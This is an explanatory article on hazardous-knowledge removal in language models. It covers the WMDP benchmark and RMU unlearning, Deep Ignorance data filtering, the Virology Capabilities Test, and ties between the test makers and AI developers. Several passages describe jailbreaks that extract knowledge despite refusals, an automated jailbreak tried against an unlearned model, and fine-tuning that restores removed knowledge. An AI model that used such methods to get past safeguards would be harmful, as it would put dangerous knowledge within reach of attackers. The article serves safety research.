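# Organizations and collaborations behind hazardous-knowledge removal research

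## What hazardous-knowledge removal is and who works on it

Hazardous-knowledge removal is a small branch of AI safety research that tries to keep AI models from having information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It usually focuses on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learn from an enormous and loosely sorted body of text. A model trained on most of the published virology literature learns the few parts a bioterrorist would want along with everything a nurse or vaccine researcher would want. Since 2023, a handful of nonprofits, companies, university groups and government institutes have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from models or prevent them from learning it.

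Developers' own statements about their models explain much of the interest in removing hazardous knowledge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year because of the biological and chemical abilities of its ChatGPT Agent. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), cites both cases and adds that models anyone can download tended to trail the closed ones by only six to twelve months.

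### Refusing and not knowing

Most developers rely on refusal. They train a finished model on many harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, until it declines such requests by itself. The model still has the knowledge, just as a pharmacist who refuses to sell a drug without a prescription still has it in stock, where a liar or a burglar could get it. A pharmacy that never stocked the drug would have nothing to give up. The equivalent of the lie in AI is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally decline.

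Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without hazardous knowledge is inherently safer, because even a successful jailbreak cannot extract it. Similarly, EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which accompanies the paper of the same name, says that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of the *Deep Ignorance* paper, offer an explanation for why refusal is so easy to remove. They say that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, so a little more training brings them back.

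The difference matters most once people can download a model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your interactions with it. The companies that let you take it home publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

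A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen what users type and what the model returns, close accounts, and replace the model overnight. None of these controls work on a copy on someone else's computer. The developer cannot recall that copy, and its new owner can train it further on anything. Refusal is among the first behaviors lost, sometimes by accident, because even benign training may undo it, as EleutherAI points out. If the model lacks some knowledge, an owner who wants it has to find it elsewhere and add it.

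Removal can also be useful for closed models. Some companies let customers train a private version of a closed model on their own data, which can reintroduce hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues propose that the company remove it again after the customer's training and before deploying the model.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights has limits too, because the model can still use information it finds with a search tool or reads in a scientific paper pasted into the prompt. Removal can also hinder legitimate work, since much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and bad purposes. Security staff, for example, need to understand attacks. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that developers offer the general public the model with this knowledge removed and give the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

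### The vocabulary of removal

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs text, at least hundreds of millions of documents for a modern model, through a program that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. A model gains nearly all of its factual knowledge during this stage.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It tends to change how the model behaves much more than what it knows. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, and so is the cheapest way to remove refusal, which is one reason the term appears in research on both adding safeguards and removing them.

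*Pretraining data filtering* removes hazardous documents from the training data before training begins. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software sorts them, and it lets some hazardous knowledge through and discards some harmless biology. Only the organization that trains the model can filter its data, and if it later changes what it counts as hazardous, it has to train the model again from the beginning.

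*Machine unlearning* changes the weights of a model that already has hazardous knowledge so that it no longer does. The idea came from privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company must also deal with any model that has learned from it. Early methods therefore erased particular records or facts. Removing a whole domain is harder because nobody can list everything that belongs to it, so a method must use a limited set of examples to remove knowledge that those examples don't cover.

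Those recordings correspond to the *forget set*, the data whose content the model should lose. The coach also needs samples of what must survive, such as the actor's diction and the lines of the play, and these correspond to the *retain set*. Many unlearning methods turn the pair into a single quantity for the training program to make as small as possible. In the form that Li and colleagues use, it reads

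L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is large while the model still processes the forget set as an expert would, and shrinks as that processing moves toward the researchers' target. L_retain grows as the model's processing of the retain set drifts from the original model's. The number α sets the weight of L_retain relative to L_forget. The model loses abilities it should keep if α is too small, and keeps hazardous knowledge if α is too large.

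The choice of forget and retain sets matters at least as much as the formula, since neither set specifies how the method should treat material outside both. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still uses specialist papers and documents as its forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as its retain set, as Li and colleagues did two years earlier. Wikipedia articles represent general knowledge reasonably well, but they provide little information about where ordinary virology should end and hazardous virology begin.

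*Knowledge localization* combines features of filtering and unlearning. The developer trains the model so that chosen knowledge gathers in a small part of the weights, then deletes that part.

Asking about *proxy knowledge* is a way to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing it, much as an employer could gauge whether an applicant can pick locks by asking about the parts inside a lock. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is what any textbook contains, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The highest is knowledge of direct use in an attack, such as how to bring down a power grid. Proxy knowledge lies between them, in subjects such as expert-level virology or reverse engineering, and is a precursor to the highest level, closely related to it, or a component of it. The group's Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a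 public multiple-choice test, covers this middle level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

A low score on a proxy test for hazardous knowledge is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that fails the questions probably lacks what an attacker would need. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Both interpretations assume that a model that lacks the proxy knowledge also lacks the hazardous knowledge.

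*Tamper resistance* is the amount of further training or modification needed to restore what a safeguard removed. Researchers usually measure it in training steps, each a small update of the weights, and in tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text. They distinguish adversarial fine-tuning, which uses material chosen to bring the knowledge back, from benign fine-tuning, which uses unrelated material. EleutherAI distinguishes resistance from robustness and claims only resistance. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited good data, and it counts a safeguard as resistant if the model, after tampering, still scores below one that never had the safeguard. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails but not that it will hold, because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, somebody may find a better attack than the ones they tried.

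### The stages of a removal project

A removal project begins with a decision about which knowledge is hazardous. Specialists from universities and biosecurity nonprofits draw up threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack would proceed and where an AI model might help. Their judgments determine what the rest of the project can achieve, and some are difficult. Li and colleagues mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of their test because removing it would make a model less useful to honest users. They also wrote chemistry questions but did not remove chemistry knowledge from any model, because they doubted that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

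The next step is writing the test, which takes dozens of experts and a good deal of administration. This suits research nonprofits working with companies that already sell data and evaluations. For WMDP, at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Experts also looked for sensitive content, and outside lawyers assessed the whole test for compliance with United States export controls. Multiple-choice questions are quick to score and make results easy to compare between laboratories, but a model can sometimes guess the right option from how the options look.

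The people who write the test questions often also collect the forget set, since the papers behind the questions are the obvious choice. Other groups then reuse it. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP collection of biology papers to build their filter, and again as training material when they tried to restore the knowledge. The questions in their main test came from the same body of papers. A shared collection makes projects comparable, but a gap in it can go unnoticed in the filter, the restoration attempt and the test.

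Who trains or edits the model depends largely on money. Unlearning needs only a finished open-weight model and modest computing power, so a university group can do it. Filtering requires training a model from scratch. AI companies do this routinely, but EleutherAI observes that cost has long kept academic and nonprofit researchers from studying pretraining, and hopes that falling hardware prices will let more of them do so.

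The next step is to try to restore the knowledge. This is best done by people who did not build the safeguard, because they have less reason to go easy on it. University groups and government institutes do much of this work. Partners in a single project can also divide the building and testing between them. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the pretraining and filtering, while Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards.

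The participants' interests differ most at the last stage, publication. Nonprofits and universities tend to release papers, code and often the models. Using proxy knowledge makes this possible, though O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered pretraining data out of caution. Companies disclose less, which EleutherAI attributes to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data. EleutherAI also complains that developers who mention filtering do not describe their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made.

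### The actors

Eight organizations recur in this work. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, describes itself as a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco. Its field-building consists of providing money, computing power and courses to other researchers. Scale AI mainly provides training data, model evaluations and AI systems for businesses and governments, according to its *About* page. Fortune (2024) reports that Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo started the company in 2016 in the startup program Y Combinator. SecureBio works on defenses against catastrophic pandemics. Its *Find out more* page lists Kevin Esvelt, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a co-founder, and SecureBio says its detection arm grew out of a project that began in an MIT research group in 2021.

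EleutherAI, unusually for a nonprofit, trains and releases open-weight models in order to study them. UK AISI is a British government research body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It shares people with Oxford. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* listed Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning who leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), among the institute's full-time staff in its early days. Anthropic is the only one of the eight that develops leading commercial models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki. MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of work on AI safety.

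The founding years below for EleutherAI, UK AISI and MATS are the ones commonly given.

| Body | Kind | Country | Founded | Part played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Research nonprofit | United States | 2022 | Led the WMDP benchmark with Scale AI |
| Scale AI | Data and evaluation company | United States | 2016 | Co-developed WMDP |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity nonprofit | United States | Not confirmed (detection arm 2021) | Contributed biosecurity expertise to WMDP |
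| EleutherAI | Research nonprofit | United States | 2020 | Filtered the data and trained the models for *Deep Ignorance* |
| UK AISI | Government research body | United Kingdom | 2023 | Led the attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models |
| OATML | University research group | United Kingdom | Not confirmed | Took part in *Deep Ignorance* through researchers it shares with UK AISI |
| Anthropic | AI developer | United States | 2021 | Studies the filtering of its own pretraining data |
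| MATS | Research mentorship program | United States | 2021 | Supports junior researchers who work on unlearning and knowledge localization |

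## The WMDP consortium of the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and SecureBio

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI brought together the WMDP consortium, a group of universities, consultants and companies that wrote a public test of hazardous knowledge and built a method for removing that knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues released both in March 2024. Later projects have reused the consortium's test questions, its collection of biology papers or both, so its decisions about what counts as hazardous still matter to the field.

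To explain the need for the work, the members cited the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which warned that language models could help people develop biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Governments and the large AI companies were already writing tests for such abilities, but they kept the tests private, and most covered only a few specific routes to an attack. Li and colleagues argue that this secrecy held back research on safeguards. University researchers had no common test to show whether they had removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

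Li and colleagues don't explain how the group formed, beyond writing that the Center convened it in collaboration with Scale AI. The release came just over four months after the order. That is a short time to recruit dozens of specialists and have them write and check more than 4,000 questions, so some of the work may well have begun before the order.

### Members and their roles

The consortium was made up of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. Most affiliations listed in the WMDP paper are universities, including Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon in the United States, Keio University in Japan, Ariel University in Israel and the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India. Besides Scale AI, the companies include the defense contractor RTX BBN Technologies and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The preprint has 57 authors,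 and the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 46.

Li and colleagues did not publish each person's contribution, but their author notes give a rough ranking. Nathaniel Li, of the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, shares first place with Alexander Pan of Berkeley. Anjali Gopal, of SecureBio and MIT, shares second place with Summer Yue and Daniel Berrios of Scale AI. All four people in the third tier held positions at the Center. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center jointly advised the project, and the correspondence address is the Center's.

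Earlier publications suggest what each group contributed. Gopal co-wrote a 2023 paper with Lennart Justen, Nathan Helm-Burger and Kevin Esvelt on whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. All four joined the WMDP project. Justen, like Gopal, listed both SecureBio and MIT as affiliations, while Esvelt listed only MIT although he co-founded SecureBio. The biology in WMDP therefore probably owes most to this group. The removal method grew out of representation engineering, a way of steering a model by changing its internal signals, which Andy Zou, Long Phan and others connected with the Center had described the year before WMDP.

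Scale AI contributed about ten authors. Its *Introducing WMDP* presented the benchmark as the company's own publication, made in partnership with the Center. Separately, Scale AI has commercial relations with developers whose models the benchmark might assess.

Li, Gopal, Justen and Rishub Tamirisa all appear again in the later history of this research. Tamirisa was a much less prominent name on the paper and was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign at the time.

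### From threat models to questions

The specialists wrote a threat model for each field before they wrote any questions. In biology, they described a sequence from forming a plan, through a cycle of designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, because they expected advances in synthetic biology to add most of the new risk there. The test includes little about agents such as anthrax, which can kill many people but do not spread between them.

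The biologists also left gaps on purpose. They covered the release of an agent only through the history of weapons programs and attacks, and they considered some areas of dual-use biology unsuitable even to list publicly. A low score on the biology questions therefore gives little direct information about the parts of the chain that worried the biologists most.

The cybersecurity threat model has four stages. An attacker gathers information about a target, finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it, delivers that code, and then keeps control of the machine undetected. Well over half of the cybersecurity questions concern the second stage, and only about twenty concern the first. Li and colleagues explain that finding a flaw in a valuable target takes great skill and sometimes years of work, but people with far less skill can use the result once somebody has packaged it. They also expected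 language models to be especially helpful with this stage, which involves reading large amounts of messy code and data.

Chemistry is the smallest part of the WMDP benchmark, with about 400 questions. Its threat model covers the path from obtaining materials to using a weapon, and much of it concerns the difficulty of working outside a regulated laboratory.

One objection to this work is that equipment and materials may be harder for a would-be attacker to get than information, so removing the information from a model would make little difference. The group replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get around equipment shortages or controls on materials. It also argued that knowing about a more dangerous threat adds some risk even if other obstacles remain. These replies support testing models for hazardous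 knowledge, but they don't establish how much safety a developer gains by removing it.

From the threat models, the specialists wrote questions about material that lies close to hazardous knowledge. They did this in three ways, according to what the field allowed:

- A *precursor* is something a person would normally have to learn first. Published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones.
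- A *neighbor* is a less sensitive question on the same topic. Some topics in chemistry range from harmless to very dangerous, and the writers chose questions near the boundary.
- A *component* is one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a question can deal with one of them alone. The writers favored parts with mainly offensive uses.

All the questions have four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

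### Review and cost

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their public test of weapons knowledge might serve as a roadmap for attackers, so they reviewed it in several stages. Besides the quality check by two experts from different organizations, specialists in each field looked for sensitive content by their own standards, and the group dropped any question a specialist flagged.

Most concerns were about biology and chemistry. For those fields, the group had two more experts judge whether each question was sensitive, a step it called cross-checking. The cybersecurity questions did not go through this step.

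Outside lawyers then helped assess the test under two sets of American export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military goods and related technical information, and the Export Administration Regulations cover many products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. These rules matter to a research group because they can treat sharing technical information with foreigners as an export, and foreigners can read anything on a public website.

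The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release. That is cheap for specialist writing with several rounds of review. But the total is a large sum for a university group to spend on a test before trying any removal method, which helps explain why later groups reused the questions.

The number of questions fell to 3,668 within months. Biology went from 1,520 to 1,273, cybersecurity from 2,225 to 1,987, and chemistry from 412 to 408. Nearly half of the reduction in biology came from questions about viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues give the new total in their conference abstract but don't explain the change there. Results from the two versions are not strictly comparable, since even an unmodified model scores slightly differently on them.

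### How CUT became RMU

The group called its first removal method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, or CUT. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, that the next layer takes as input. CUT changed the model's weights so that hazardous text produced different activations.

The researchers wanted the model to process text from the forget set as a beginner would. For each topic, they gave the model one sentence calling it a novice and another calling it an expert. They subtracted the expert sentence's activations from the novice sentence's and took the difference as the direction from expertise to ignorance. Training then pushed the model's activations in that direction whenever the text came from the forget set.

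CUT worked, although the explanation was wrong. After the first release, the researchers tested its parts separately and found that it succeeded because it made the activations much larger. A random direction did just as well as long as the size stayed the same. The researchers dropped the novice and expert sentences and renamed the simpler method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

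RMU uses the general form L = L_forget + α · L_retain. Its two parts are

L_forget = average over forget-set text x of ‖M_new(x) − c · u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set text x of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

Here M_old(x) is the original model's activations at one chosen layer for the text x, and M_new(x) is the activations at the same layer of the model in training. u is a fixed random direction, and c determines how far the activations should move along it. The double bars with the small 2 denote the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

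L_forget reaches zero when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations, c · u. The later layers then receive only this noise and cannot produce sensible output from it. L_retain reaches zero when harmless text produces exactly the activations it did before. The researchers set α at 1,200 for one of their models and 350 for another, so training heavily penalized even small changes in the activations for harmless text.

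The method takes little compute because it calculates the loss at a single layer, changes weights in only three layers and needs a few hundred updates at most. It also doesn't need the test questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* explains that the method removes whole topics because even collecting the most hazardous information would create a risk that somebody could leak or steal it.

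For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the questions. For cybersecurity, the researchers collected text from GitHub, had another language model rate each passage, and kept those rated highest for detail about offensive techniques. They also assembled retain sets of ordinary biology and computer science text, but text so similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. They used Wikipedia articles instead and published the unused retain sets in case others could make better use of them.

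### What RMU did to the models

Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models: Zephyr-7B from Hugging Face, Yi-34B from the Chinese developer 01.AI, and Mixtral-8x7B from the French developer Mistral AI. All three date from 2023 and are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge but not chemistry knowledge. They tested what remained with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 mostly academic subjects that Hendrycks and others published in 2020. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

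| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

All the WMDP scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, and the models lost no more than two points on MMLU. The biology scores stayed too far above 25% to be explained by chance on a test of more than a thousand questions. The gap could reflect knowledge that RMU missed, or questions whose wording gives the answer away.

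Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that removed the most biology knowledge left the model with a biology score of 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. Another lowered the biology score by only four points and reduced the model's score on a conversation test to the minimum. The comparison was weak, though, because the researchers had to adapt two of the three methods from image recognition, and one of those was already known to perform poorly without access to most of the data it should remove.

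The small overall loss on MMLU also hides much larger losses in virology and computer security, because each is only one of the exam's 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, no better than guessing, and from 65% to 45% in computer security. Yi-34B lost even more in both subjects. These are ordinary questions that a student might face. Scores in college biology and college computer science, which are further from the forget sets, fell by no more than six points on either model.

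The researchers found that removing subjects unrelated to weapons also damaged knowledge of related fields. When they used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37%. Removing economics did much less damage to econometrics, which dropped from 45.6% to 41.2%. The size of the loss seems to depend on how closely the subjects overlap, and a developer would have to measure it for each new topic.

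### Was the knowledge gone?

A model can answer a test question wrongly and still have the knowledge, so the researchers looked for it inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the right answers from the model's activations at each layer. The probe did only slightly better than chance, so the model probably did not hold the answers in an easily readable form, though a more elaborate search might have found more.

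They also ran an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B, which defeated the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. Against the version without the hazardous knowledge, the attack had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a powerful chip. The announcement presents this as a general finding that jailbreaking fails, but the experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Two of the paper's authors, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had helped invent the attack and knew it well, but people with no stake in RMU might have tried other approaches.

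When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the cybersecurity forget set after applying RMU, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Li and colleagues state that RMU cannot prevent this. They place such recovery outside their threat model, which assumes a company that keeps its weights private and controls any training its customers do. That company can apply RMU again after a customer's fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, so the Center for AI Safety told its readers that the method does not reduce the risks from such models. University groups later put RMU through much harder tests.

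RMU therefore offers the least protection to open-weight models, where removal would be most useful, and works best for companies that already have other controls.

### The 122 withheld questions

During review, experts excluded 122 biology questions from the WMDP benchmark as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. These questions can be used to check the benchmark's assumption that a model without proxy knowledge also lacks the more hazardous knowledge related to it.

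Before RMU was applied, Zephyr-7B did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. Afterward, its scores on both sets fell to a similar level. RMU had therefore removed some knowledge that reviewers considered too dangerous to release, although the researchers had targeted only related topics. This is the most direct evidence that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for more sensitive ones.

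The evidence is still narrow. With only 122 questions, luck typically shifts a score by about four percentage points. The same writers also wrote the public and private questions in the same format, so a method that works on one set should work fairly well on the other. The group did not run a comparable check for cybersecurity, or test whether a model that fails the private questions would be any less useful to someone planning an attack over many conversations.

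### Dual use and approved users

The damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security would affect people with good reasons to ask about those subjects. The group proposed reserving the full model for approved professionals, an arrangement called structured access. OpenAI had already set a precedent by giving some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions.

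Structured access turns a technical problem into an administrative one, because somebody has to verify who an applicant is and what they intend to do, which banks call "know your customer". Li and colleagues mention this requirement but do not work out who would set the rules or how a student or a researcher at a small foreign institute would qualify. The arrangement also depends on the full model staying on the developer's computers, since an approved user who could download the weights could pass them on.

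The consortium considers removal more promising in biology than in cybersecurity. Security staff need most of the knowledge that attackers use, whereas doctors and vaccine researchers can manage without, say, the history of bioweapons programs. Even in biology, the consortium also recommends other measures, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA and improving oversight of automated laboratories.

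### What the benchmark is for in 2026

The consortium originally intended WMDP to help developers measure a model's hazardous knowledge and researchers compare methods of removing it. It also suggested that a score above some threshold might trigger a fuller evaluation, in which biosecurity experts would question the model directly.

A threshold score on the test no longer works well. GPT-4 already scored 82.2% in biology when the consortium tested it in 2024, and any threshold low enough to be useful would now include practically every capable model. The test is therefore little help in judging which of today's strongest models is more dangerous. The consortium warned that a fixed set of questions would fall behind as threats changed. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer from memory without understanding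 much. The questions have also been public for more than two years.

These weaknesses matter less when researchers compare removal methods. They need a model that starts with a high score, and then they measure how far the score falls and what else the model loses. Researchers still use WMDP this way in 2026, mostly with open-weight models of modest size. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, keeps the same kinds of forget and retain sets. Li and colleagues cautioned that a low score after removal can still give false reassurance, and recommended using other safety tests alongside WMDP, including ones based on open-ended conversation.

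## How the benchmark makers are tied to AI developers

Since 2024, the three organizations that led the work on WMDP have developed closer ties to the companies whose models their tests measure. SecureBio licenses its tests to developers, Meta has bought a large stake in Scale AI, and the director of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI. These connections matter because developers rely on such groups to decide which knowledge is dangerous enough to remove and to check whether a model still has it.

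### What each organization sells and gives away

Of the three, SecureBio works most directly with developers on biological risk. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025. The team licensed tests to several leading developers, assessed models before their release and measured how human experts did on the same questions. It also supplied training data and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering pretraining data. Mueller and Donoughe say this material directly informed the design of several frontier models, but they don't name the models or developers.

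SecureBio also works for governments. After receiving an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SecureBio (2026) announced a three-year contract to develop biological tests for the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a group led by the research organization FAR.AI. It publishes many of its results for free, including a public dashboard that scores models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures.

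Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, explains that Scale AI labels training data for other companies. A developer can therefore buy data from the same company that co-wrote a public test for hazardous knowledge in AI models.

The Center for AI Safety provides the WMDP questions and a newsletter for free. Its ties to AI developers are mainly through its leaders.

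### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with researchers from MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The VCT tests whether a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong, whereas WMDP mostly tests what a student could learn from papers. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that a typical question describes how someone has been growing a virus and what has failed, and asks for the most likely cause.

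Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the 322 multiple-choice questions, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. Many questions came from niche problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include images. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* adds that PhD-level virologists validated the questions, and that the writers looked for tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, so that the answers would be hard to find by web search. Like WMDP, the test excludes overtly hazardous material, and SecureBio says it also leaves out general molecular biology methods.

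The researchers gave experts questions from their own specialties that they had not helped write or review. The experts averaged only 22.1% with internet access, although some of the material was what a competent lab researcher should know, according to eWeek. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. GPT-4o, released a year earlier, did better than about half the experts.

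The experts' score looks strangely low for people answering questions about their own work. The format probably explains part of it, since SecureBio's similar tests require all the correct options, so a partly right answer can count as wrong. A virologist may also miss a question based on another virologist's unusual problem if they have never encountered it themselves. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the breadth of the models' knowledge than of the competence of virologists.

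Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from the results that public access to such models raises the risk of biological weapons by orders of magnitude. The VCT can't establish that, because it measures answers to questions, not what people can do in a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP, many of whose questions reminded them of a science quiz. But they doubt that a high score on any such test shows that amateurs could build a weapon.

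The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, helped fund the VCT through its AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The developers also saw the results months before the public did. Chow reports that OpenAI responded by citing new safeguards against biological misuse, while Anthropic included its scores in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Google declined to comment.

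The test has since become a standard reference. Mueller and Donoughe write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model cards or risk frameworks. But developers don't always use the whole VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for questions without images. It counts 279 questions in the full test, where SecureBio counts 322, and excludes 172, leaving 107. Beam's score is therefore not directly comparable with scores on the full test. The report compares it with an expert score of 21.1% on the smaller set, and warns that the results measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

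SecureBio's own assessments are more consistent. In April 2026, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, beating every expert who had taken the test. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That is only about ten points higher than o3 scored when the VCT was released, so the test can still distinguish between strong models. Comparing models with experts is now much less useful, because the best models have outscored all of the experts.

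### Owners, advisers and a security company

The largest financial tie is Meta's stake in Scale AI. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to press reports at the time, and Alexandr Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's AI work. The deal came more than a year after WMDP's release, so it cannot have influenced the benchmark's questions. Any comparison Scale AI now publishes of Meta's models with its rivals' comes from a company Meta partly owns.

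Hendrycks began advising Elon Musk on safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023, before WMDP appeared. The WMDP paper, by Li and colleagues, lists xAI among its affiliations and Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, among its authors. Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI in 2024. He told Goldman that Scale would pay him $12 a year and xAI paid him $1, and that he held no equity through any of his advisory roles. A conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), also says he has a symbolic salary and no equity at xAI.

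Sums like these create no significant financial motive. But the roles give Hendrycks working relationships with companies whose models his organization evaluates, and readers of its research may want to know about them. The link between the Center for AI Safety and xAI grew in June 2026, when the center appointed Devin Kim, a former leader at xAI, as its president (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, started it in 2023, the year they helped devise the automated jailbreak that the WMDP group later tried against RMU. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in Forbes' Bosnian edition. About 15,000 people use the company's online arena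 to try to make models misbehave. Gray Swan uses the data to train an automated attacker and a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers.

Gray Swan (2026) said that it had raised $40 million and that 11 recent system cards for frontier models cite its work. Forbes reports that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He therefore helps govern a customer whose models his company, Gray Swan, tests. This is a more direct conflict than any of Hendrycks's advisory roles.

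Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan too, which caused a public dispute in 2024. The Center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for advanced AI. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company whose tools seemed suited to the audits the bill would require. Gray Swan answered that it was not an auditing company and would not become one. It also said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, but stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

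### Does dependence affect the findings?

Critics worry that the people who define hazardous knowledge depend on the companies whose models they test. A test maker that annoys a developer could lose license fees and early access to the next model, so it might soften its reports or avoid awkward questions. Test makers can also have an incentive to overstate risks, because alarming results create demand for more tests, better filters and security products, which some of them supply.

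SecureBio depends partly on the AI developers whose models it evaluates. In its rules for assessments, it says it asks some companies to cover its costs. It also asks for versions of a model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Its access to GPT-5.5 lasted about a week. The OpenAI Foundation has separately given $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection arm. SecureBio says the terms keep that money from the team that evaluates models.

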